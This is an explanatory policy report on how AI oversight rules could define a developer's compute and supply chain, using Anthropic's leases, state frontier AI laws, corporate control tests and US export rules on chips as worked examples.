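# Defining an AI developer's compute and supply chain for oversight

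## What is there to draw a boundary around, and why does oversight need one?

An AI developer's compute perimeter is the set of computing resources that a given rule treats as the developer's. Compute means computing power for training or running AI models, together with the specialised chips that supply it. Rules on advanced AI often rely on compute because chips are physical objects and their work leaves records, whereas regulators have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. But a developer need not own the chips it uses. Large companies such as Google and Meta have the money to buy chips and build data centres, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others for computing power, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. These younger companies may rent chips from cloud companies or lease them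 from firms that banks finance, and other companies often run the data centres. Some of the data, labour and testing also comes from outside. A rule that requires a developer to report "its compute" is therefore unclear until someone defines which computing resources count as the developer's.

### Units

AI chips do two main kinds of work. Training produces or changes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Inference runs a finished model to get outputs, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question. The same chip can do both, and a company can switch it between them at short notice.

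A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs run well below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data. If a job reaches 40% of the peak, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Some US state laws class a company as a frontier developer above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On these assumptions, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 100,000 H100s working for 29 days.

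Most large developers use several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The conversion must compare speeds at the same numerical precision, as Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows. According to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, a server with 16 of these chips has a peak of 20.8 petaflops, or 1.3 petaflops per chip (a petaflop, here, is 10^15 FLOP per second). That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than 16-bit. The H100's 8-bit peak is about 1.98 petaflops, so one Trainium2 is about 0.66 of an H100-equivalent. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed instead would give 1.3 H100-equivalents, doubling the estimated compute of every Trainium2 site.

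H100-equivalents measure how much computing capacity exists at a given moment. GPU-hours measure how long chips were in use, and total FLOP measures how much arithmetic they did. A company can have a lot of capacity without using it to train anything large. Public announcements often use dollars or gigawatts of electricity instead, and nobody can convert those into H100-equivalents without knowing which chips the money or power is for.

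### One developer's compute in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented case because it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which under US law requires a company to describe its business. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in an amendment of 10 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that sum, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and payments continue until 2045. Many of these commitments are for chips that nobody has installed yet, so the total is a poor measure of the compute Anthropic can use today.

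Anthropic owns very little by comparison. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun. These sums cover different periods, so their ratio means little. A fairer comparison is with the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

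The table uses the supplier list in Tom's Hardware, with a later figure for Google from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

| Supplier | Chips | Stated amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year equipment leases; no exit except on default |
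| Google | TPUs | About $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | No exit except for Microsoft's breach or late delivery |
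| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Anthropic pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Most of it lapses if Lambda fails to secure its building in time |
| AMD | AMD | Probably above $20 billion | Hardware supply, starting in 2027 |

Project Rainier, in Indiana, is the clearest case of renting, because Anthropic uses the site but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, owns it. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* describes it as AWS's largest infrastructure project, intended for building and deploying new versions of Claude. It had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips when AWS switched it on in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. That is about 330,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic used the whole site for one training run, at the 40% rate assumed above,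 the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from a rival, SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX wrote in its share prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at its COLOSSUS II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at the older COLOSSUS (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Other chips belong to companies that neither build models nor run clouds. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal, announced on 26 October, in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. An earlier company of this type carries about $35 billion of debt. Before Anthropic's own filing became public, an outsider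 had to reconstruct that arrangement from four other companies' filings, as Cape Fear Advisors did in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Other companies own and operate the buildings. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that under "Anthropic Direct", Anthropic's plan for dedicated data centres, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute. Cape Fear Advisors also found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus in the July filing of TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner.

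Anthropic does control which jobs run on which chips. Forlini reports that it has built software to assign jobs across its various clouds. It treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Someone watching a building from outside would therefore learn little about what its chips were doing that week.

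The list of suppliers also changes. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, more than half of what it had spent on all compute and infrastructure in the previous six months. A regulator working from a list of long-term contracts would have missed these purchases.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, but they also invest in it, buy and resell its models, and compete with it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds. These ties don't give the suppliers control of Anthropic. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company is to hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a separate trust chooses most of the board, and the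 shares that strategic partners mainly hold carry no general vote.

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, but AI developers also need material to train their models on. They buy text, code and images, pay contractors to write and grade answers, and commission training environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Outside firms also test models for dangerous abilities. In this field, "vendors" usually means these suppliers, and some of them use large amounts of compute of their own.

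OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends on outsiders somewhat differently. It signed a five-year, $300 billion deal with the software and cloud company Oracle, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025), and Oracle supplies it with capacity at a site in Abilene, Texas. Abilene is part of Stargate, a $500 billion building plan. OpenAI, Oracle and two investors, SoftBank and MGX, expect to share the cost, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A regulator's main problem with Anthropic is how to treat a tenant, but for Stargate it would also have to decide how much of a jointly funded project to count as OpenAI's.

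### Companies, chips, work and suppliers

A boundary can enclose companies, chips, the work behind a particular model, or outside suppliers. In Anthropic's case, one line plainly would not take in all of these, though people often talk as if it would. If the boundary is too narrow, activity moves outside it, sometimes to avoid oversight and sometimes only because renting is cheaper than owning. If it is too wide, unrelated businesses come under rules that make no sense for them, and two firms may both count the same chip.

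If a rule applied to only one legal entity, a developer could set up a second company, move fifty researchers and a contract for 20,000 chips into it, and license the results back. The developer's reported compute would fall by 20,000 chips, but its research would continue as before. A lawmaker might respond by extending the rule to every company with a large financial stake in the developer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by October 2025, according to Observer, so the broader rule would cover Amazon's warehouses and shops. It would also treat Amazon and Google, which compete with each other, as parts of one developer.

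A boundary around the chips a developer owns would leave out Project Rainier, the SpaceX sites and the equipment leases, which make up most of what Anthropic uses. A boundary around every chip at every site a developer uses would include chips that other companies use. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and its owner trains its own models on 60,000 and rents 40,000 to another developer. If the owner reports what it owns and the tenant reports what it rents, the total is 140,000. If both report the whole site, the total is 200,000. Resold models can also lead to double counting. When a customer of Amazon's cloud uses Claude on Amazon's chips, Amazon and Anthropic can each reasonably claim those GPU-hours.

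Much of the arithmetic used to develop a model happens before or alongside the final training run, in experiments and in generating training text. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP for the final run and another 0.5 × 10^26 to generate training text with a different model. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss this developer if it counted only the final run, but would cover it if it counted both, since the total is 1.3 × 10^26. Counting everything a model ever does would also be a mistake, because a small model could then pass the threshold just by being popular. A model with 10 billion internal numbers needs roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP to process one token, which is a word or piece of a word. If its users put 10 trillion tokens a day through it, inference alone would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 500 days.

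A developer under a research limit could pay a vendor to run experiments on the vendor's chips and buy only the findings. A boundary that covered only the developer's own staff and compute contracts would miss those experiments. But a supply chain has no natural end. Observer relays a Financial Times report of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, and banks lend the money for the chips. A generator company affects whether Anthropic can train a model, but it has no say in how the model behaves, so it would be absurd to require it to test models for safety.

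### How the purpose of a rule changes the boundary

None of these boundaries is correct in the abstract. COLOSSUS II, with two developers on one site, shows how much depends on the rule.

For a reporting rule, who should report depends on what the government wants to know. If it wants to know how much AI compute is in the country, each chip should be counted once, and it is simplest for SpaceX to report the whole site. If it wants to know which companies could train a very large model, Anthropic has to report the part it rents, because a company needs access to chips to train a model but doesn't need to own them. The two reports will overlap, which is harmless as long as nobody adds them together.

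Safety duties, such as testing a model before release, belong with the company that makes decisions about the model. SpaceX can see how much power Anthropic's chips draw, but it has no particular reason to know what Claude can do, and Anthropic would not want it to. For these duties, the amount of compute matters mainly as a sign that a model is large enough to need testing.

A boundary drawn for security depends more on physical sites and who has access to them. To run Claude on rented machines, Anthropic has to load the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) onto them, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The boundary therefore has to include the rented machines and any technicians who can reach them, whoever employs them. It can leave out an Anthropic sales office that has no access to the weights.

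Export controls are rules on which countries and companies may obtain advanced chips. For these rules, the boundary has to include who uses the chips and where those users are, as well as who owns the chips and where they are kept, because someone on another continent can remotely use a chip in Tennessee.

A limit on research is the most demanding kind to oversee. Suppose governments agreed to cap the compute that developers may spend on making models more capable, while leaving them free to serve their customers. A cap on Anthropic's chips would restrict both activities. To cap only research, someone would have to separate it from serving customers within a pool that Anthropic runs as one resource, then add any research that vendors do on its behalf. The chips would look the same in either case, so an inspector would need records of the jobs that ran on them.

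## Which companies count as the developer?

Rules on AI developers usually place duties on a company, and three US states now have laws that define which companies they cover. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, though many of its duties start a year later, according to the National Law Review.

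### The wording of the three laws

All three laws start from the frontier model, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person, which can be a company, who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, whether directly or through intermediaries.

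The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same definitions apart from cross-references. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same affiliate and revenue tests, but it defines a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", with no mention of what the person intends to use.

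The larger difference is in the definition of "person". New York and Illinois define it to include partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", but limit it to nongovernmental bodies, which excludes government laboratories. SB 53 does not define the term.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
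| Several companies as one "person" | No definition | Yes, if they act in concert | Yes, if they act in concert |
| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must name their main owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers need a yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Suppose one company trains a model with 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP and a second company, with the same owner, trains it further with 0.5 × 10^26. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 passes the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself. On a literal reading of the California text, neither is a frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the first company's compute counts toward the second's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. In New York and Illinois, the regulator has the easier argument that the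 two companies acted in concert and are therefore one person.

### Duties of the developer, revenue of the group

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois it may not punish certain employees who report dangers.

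Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires them to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Frontier developers below the revenue line still have duties, but the states have much weaker means of enforcing them.

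These laws consider affiliates only when adding up revenue. If a lab with $100 million of revenue belongs to a retailer with $1 billion, the lab is a large frontier developer and has to write the framework, but the retailer doesn't have to do anything under these laws. An independent lab that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing is not large, because investment isn't revenue.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, points out that the test also counts company-wide revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. This is a reasonable way to find developers that can afford compliance staff, since a rich parent company can pay for its lab's paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the lab's work is.

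### What "control" means

None of the three laws defines control, although the whole affiliate test depends on it. Other American rules define it in two quite different ways. US securities regulation treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, a contract or any other means. ICANN's *How is "Affiliate" defined in the context "Exclusive Use TLD"?* uses a similar definition for the companies that run internet domain endings, and lists serving as an employee among the possible means of control. Bluetooth SIG's *My company is affiliated to another member company* instead requires more than 50% of the votes or of the ownership interest that carries the right to make decisions.

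A court interpreting the AI laws would probably choose the broader definition, because the laws' wording on affiliates closely follows the securities rules. But a developer planning for 2027 can't be sure that it will.

California may not soon settle which companies count as the developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three definitions that the department must review by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The list does not include "affiliate". Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, that which companies the law should cover is still one of the main choices in carrying it out. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that tell a company early whether the law covers it, and that outsiders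 can verify. A broad control test is hard for outsiders to verify because the agreements that give one company power over another are often private.

### Legal entity and majority ownership

The narrowest test counts only the legal entity that trained the model. A regulator can prove which entity that was with company registration papers, employment contracts and the signature on the cloud contract. The test is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it misses every subsidiary, parent and spin-off.

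The majority ownership test counts a company as part of the developer if it owns more than 50% of the developer or the developer owns more than 50% of it. Share registers show who owns these stakes. If one company owns another through a third, the register of each company in the chain is needed. New York and Illinois will collect some of this ownership information in disclosure statements. If the developer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain) is private, the statement must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. If it is publicly traded, the New York threshold rises to 50%, so an investor with 30% of a listed developer would not appear. The ultimate parent also matters in a November 2026 US rule on rented chips.

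The best-known use of an ownership test in technology controls is the affiliates rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in September 2025. Commerce keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Before the rule, these restrictions generally did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. The rule extends them to any foreign company if listed companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. For example, the restrictions apply if two listed companies hold 30% and 20%. If they hold 30% and 19%, the restrictions do not apply automatically, but the exporter must treat the stakes as a warning sign and investigate.

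The rule also doesn't restrict a blacklisted company's parent, only what the company owns, whereas the state AI laws count affiliates both above and below the developer. Commerce suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, during a trade truce with China, so it applies again unless Commerce has extended the suspension.

A fixed ownership percentage lets an exporter in another country add up the stakes without judging who really runs a company. But companies can also see exactly how to avoid the rule, since an owner can sell down to 49% and keep its influence through contracts or special voting shares.

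### Common control

Common control means that two or more companies answer to the same owner or controlling person, even if that owner has less than half the shares. To prove it, a regulator would look for shareholder agreements, shares with extra votes, rights to appoint directors, and vetoes over budgets.

Anthropic is a hard case because its founders' company and its trust divide power over it. Under a test based on votes, the founders' company would control Anthropic, while under one based on board seats, the trust would. Under the broad securities definition, both could control it, and any other business that either of them controlled might then be an affiliate of Anthropic.

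A common-control test covers an owner who has reduced its stake to 49%, but it can also bring in businesses unrelated to AI. If an investment fund controls a lab and a supermarket chain, the supermarket's revenue counts towards the lab's $500 million threshold. The test also doesn't cover dependence that falls short of control. A cloud company might supply nearly all of a lab's chips but have no right to decide what the lab trains. It could threaten to cut off the lab's supply, and a regulator would have to decide whether that threat amounts to power over the lab's policies.

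### Operational control and greenhouse-gas accounts

Operational control is the power to decide how a facility or activity is run, whoever owns it. The most developed version comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, which companies use to report their emissions. It offers three ways to set what it calls the organisational boundary:

- Under equity share, a company counts emissions in proportion to its stake.
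- Under financial control, it counts all emissions from an operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Partners who share financial control of a joint venture each count their equity share.
- Under operational control, it counts all emissions from an operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies, and none from operations where it lacks that authority.

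Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Company A owns 60% of it and controls its finances, while company B owns 40% and runs it. If both companies use equity share, A reports 60,000 tonnes and B reports 40,000. If both use financial control, A reports all 100,000 tonnes, and if both use operational control, B reports all of them.

The standard requires a company to use one approach throughout its accounts, but companies can choose different approaches. If A chooses operational control and B chooses equity share, A reports nothing and B reports 40,000 tonnes, leaving 60,000 tonnes outside both companies' direct emissions. If A chooses financial control and B chooses operational control, each reports the full 100,000 tonnes. An AI regulator that wanted a complete count would have to impose one approach on every company.

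Equity share works for quantities that can be divided, such as tonnes of carbon or numbers of chips, but not for safety duties, because nobody can carry out 60% of a decision to withhold a dangerous model. Operational control suits such duties better because it identifies the people who can stop a training run. Operating agreements, internal approval rules and records of who authorised past runs would show who has that control. However, this test can miss a parent company that leaves daily decisions to the lab but sets its budget and can replace its directors.

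### Shared management

Two companies have shared management when the same people direct both, whoever owns them. The established tests for shared management come from other industries, and none of the three state AI laws names such a test. The US Small Business Administration, for example, adds up the receipts of a firm and its affiliates to decide whether the firm is small enough for certain government contracts. It can treat two firms as affiliates if the officers or directors who control one also control the other. A state would need a similar rule for its $500 million test.

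ICANN's definition supports a similar argument because it covers control of a company through a job as well as through shares. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could also cite shared executives as evidence that two companies were acting in concert.

Shared directors and executives are easy to identify because filings and websites name them. It is harder to establish how much authority they have at each firm, or whether research staff work for both. A shared-management test would catch a sister company whose owners have deliberately avoided linking it to the developer through shares. But it would also group companies that merely have the same chief executive. In 2025 Elon Musk was chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI at once, and a simple test would have grouped all three, although other people owned most of Tesla. A narrower test could require the shared managers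 to direct AI research at both companies, but the firms could evade it by appointing a different person with the same instructions. Shared management is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a complete definition.

### Formal partnership

Companies can also develop a model together without common owners or managers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) allows a single developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that they can't avoid a threshold by dividing one project between them. The definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois have a similar effect for partnerships and joint ventures.

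A signed agreement to develop a model together is good evidence that both companies count as the developer, as are shared rights to the finished model or a joint budget. A test that requires a formal partnership will miss companies that cooperate without a written agreement, but one that is too loose will include every supplier that calls itself a "strategic partner". A sensible dividing line is whether the other company helps decide how to train the model or only sells something to the company that does. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets New York's law this way, saying that a company that only hosts, licenses or deploys someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

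### Regulating the company rather than the model

The state laws combine a compute threshold for models (10^26) with a revenue threshold for companies ($500 million). New York originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but the amendment replaced that with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Some writers would go further and drop the model threshold as the trigger.

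*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company, not the properties of any one model. It suggests that the law could apply once a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a threshold. It would still allow some requirements for particular models.

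Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Models like these also perform better when given more computing time per question, which a training threshold does not measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawmakers would need to settle many difficult questions about which computations count as training, and that different states might settle them differently.

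Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that dangerous abilities are likely to appear while a model is still in training, before anyone can tell which legal category it belongs in. Some risks also come from the company as a whole, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing research secrets. A company-wide rule can require good security before there is a finished model to test. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. They estimate that only five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

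A proposal in Lawfare for an industry self-regulatory body also focuses on companies, since its rules would bind every frontier developer. The Center for Data Innovation would focus on models instead. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on relevant capabilities and keep it up to date. That definition would cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model, which a spending trigger could miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capability tests in general are hard to write into law as a trigger because researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm.

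Their argument is strongest for duties that concern a whole organisation, such as security and the internal use of models. It is weaker for reports on particular releases, because someone still has to decide which models need one. A company-based rule also makes the grouping tests more important. If coverage depends on spending, a developer has a reason to spread its spending among several companies, so the law needs a way to count them as one.

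### One lab under every test

A hypothetical lab has $300 million of annual revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes it a frontier developer in all three states. A parent company owns 60% of it and has another $400 million of revenue. The parent appoints most of the lab's board and approves its budget, but a shareholder agreement leaves research and release decisions to the lab's executives. An investor with $50 billion of revenue owns 30%, has one board seat and supplies the lab's cloud computing. Staff own the remaining 10%. The same executives also run a sister firm with $250 million of revenue and entirely different shareholders.

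| Test | Company added to the lab | Revenue counted | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | None | $300 million | No |
| Majority ownership | Parent | $700 million | Yes |
| Common control | Parent | $700 million | Yes |
| Financial control | Parent | $700 million | Yes |
| Equity share, in the parent's accounts | Parent, with 60% of the lab's revenue | $580 million | Yes |
| Operational control | None | $300 million | No |
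| Shared management | Sister firm | $550 million | Yes |
| Formal partnership, if the investor only sells cloud services | None | $300 million | No |
| Formal partnership, if the investor helps develop the model | Investor | $50.3 billion | Yes |

The state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, so the lab is a large frontier developer on these facts. The lab has to publish the framework and can face the penalties, while the parent's revenue only counts toward the total. The investor doesn't become a frontier developer by hosting the lab's models. If the investor could also veto the lab's budget and research plans, a regulator might say that it shared control. The total revenue would then be $50.7 billion, but the lab's duties would be the same as at $700 million.

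The result depends on whether the parent's $400 million is consolidated revenue, which already includes its subsidiaries' revenue and is what parents usually publish. If it is, the lab's $300 million is part of that figure, the total is $400 million, and the lab is not large. Sales within the group raise a similar problem. If $220 million of the lab's revenue came from selling services to the parent, the two companies would take in only $480 million from outside customers. The definitions refer to "gross revenues" and don't specify whether to remove internal sales.

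If the parent sold a quarter of its shares, its stake would fall to 45%. Only the lab's $300 million would then count under the majority test, but $700 million would still count under the common-control test if the parent kept its right to appoint the board. If the parent sold all its shares in January, it would be unclear whether its revenue still counted, because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year but don't specify whether a company has to be an affiliate in that year, on the day of the test, or both.

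Under the affiliates rule, if these were foreign companies and the parent were on the Entity List, the lab would face the same restrictions because the parent's 60% stake is above the limit. If only the investor were on the list, its 30% stake would only be a warning sign. The restrictions would not extend to the sister firm in either case, because neither the parent nor the investor owns any of it.

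The sister firm would matter much more if the trigger were spending. Suppose the threshold were $1 billion a year, and the lab spent $700 million on AI research while the sister firm spent $400 million. Neither would reach the threshold alone, and if the parent did no AI research, including it would not raise the total. The full $1.1 billion would count only under a test that combined the firms because they shared executives or were treated as acting in concert.

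## Which chips count as the developer's compute?

Once a rule defines which companies make up the developer, someone still has to decide which chips count as theirs. Under an owner rule, a chip counts towards the company that holds legal title to it. Under an operator rule, it counts towards the company that keeps it running and controls access to it. Under a user rule, it counts towards the company whose jobs run on it.

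The choice between an owner rule and a user rule changes which chips Google would report. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and rents about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for a reported $900 million a month, according to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. Under an owner rule, Google would report the chips Anthropic uses, and SpaceX would report the GPUs Google rents. Under a user rule, Anthropic would report the chips it gets from Google, and Google would report the GPUs it rents from SpaceX.

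### Owner, operator and user

Ownership is the easiest of the three to prove, because invoices and asset registers show who bought the chips. But counting chips by owner reveals little about developers. In Anthropic's $63 billion equipment lease, the owner of the chips would be a finance company with no researchers or models. Balance sheets also don't reliably show who holds legal title. Under US accounting rules, a company with a long lease records its right to use the equipment as an asset, while the company that leases it out may still record the equipment itself, so a regulator who added up balance sheets could count the same chips twice.

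The operator has the power meters, door records and network logs, so it can supply good evidence about a site. A draft US export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 came close to counting chips by operator. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft's strictest terms applied to clusters of 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips "deployed by a single organization within one country". But it is often unclear who "deploys" or "operates" a chip. For example, AWS runs Project Rainier, while Anthropic decides which jobs to run there. If operating means choosing the jobs, counting chips by operator gives the same answer as counting them by user.

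A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends mostly on who uses the chips. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The company using the chips doesn't have to apply for the licence. If such a company becomes a customer after the chips arrive, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence.

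The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so the measure avoids the conversion problem with Trainium2. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, which matches the calculation in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

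BIS adds together the compute at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a provider gives one of these customers 400 H100s at each of two sites, the rule applies if the sites are linked, because the customer then has 800, but not if they are separate, because neither site reaches the threshold. Companies in the restricted countries cannot avoid the rule by using an intermediary, because it also covers customers that train or provide models for them, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

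### Applying the rules to each arrangement

The table shows which company would report the chips under the arrangements developers commonly use. A customer pays to have reserved chips available for a fixed period, and rents on-demand chips by the hour when any are available.

| Arrangement | Owner rule | Operator rule | User rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chips in its own building | Developer | Developer | Developer |
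| Leased chips in a partner's data centre | Leasing company | Partner, unless the developer's staff run the machines | Developer |
| Reserved cloud chips | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company | Developer |
| On-demand cloud chips | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, for the hours it uses |
| Site that a partner builds and runs for the developer | Usually the partner | Partner | Developer |
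| Chips that the developer has reserved but left idle | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company | Nobody, or the developer if access is enough |
| Chips serving the developer's model on another company's cloud | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company | Unclear |

A developer that rents nearly all its chips would have almost none to report under the owner and operator rules. Of the three rules, only the user rule gives a reasonable picture of such a company, but it needs further detail in the last few rows.

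Idle chips matter because a developer can start using them quickly. A company with 50,000 H100s reserved and switched off could put them all on one training run tomorrow. A user rule should therefore count chips that the developer has an exclusive right to use, even if they are idle. The BIS rule seems to work this way, since it refers to access and measures the chips' speed rather than the hours they run.

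It is better to count on-demand chips by GPU-hours used than by availability, because a large cloud company's spare chips are available to thousands of customers at once. A developer that uses 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks uses an average of 10,000 chips. But the same total could come from 40,000 chips running for three and a half days, so a report should also give the peak number of chips.

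Claude on Amazon's cloud is the hardest case. A practical test is whether Anthropic could move the chips to other work. If Anthropic has reserved the chips and could use them for research next week, they belong in its total. If Amazon decides how many chips serve Claude and could give them to another company's model, Amazon should report them, with a note that they run Claude.

### When two companies report the same chip

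If SpaceX reports as an owner and Google reports as a user, both will report the same 110,000 GPUs. Resellers can add a third report. San Francisco Compute inspects other firms' data centres and rents out their computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The data centre's owner, San Francisco Compute and the AI company that rents the chips could each report them.

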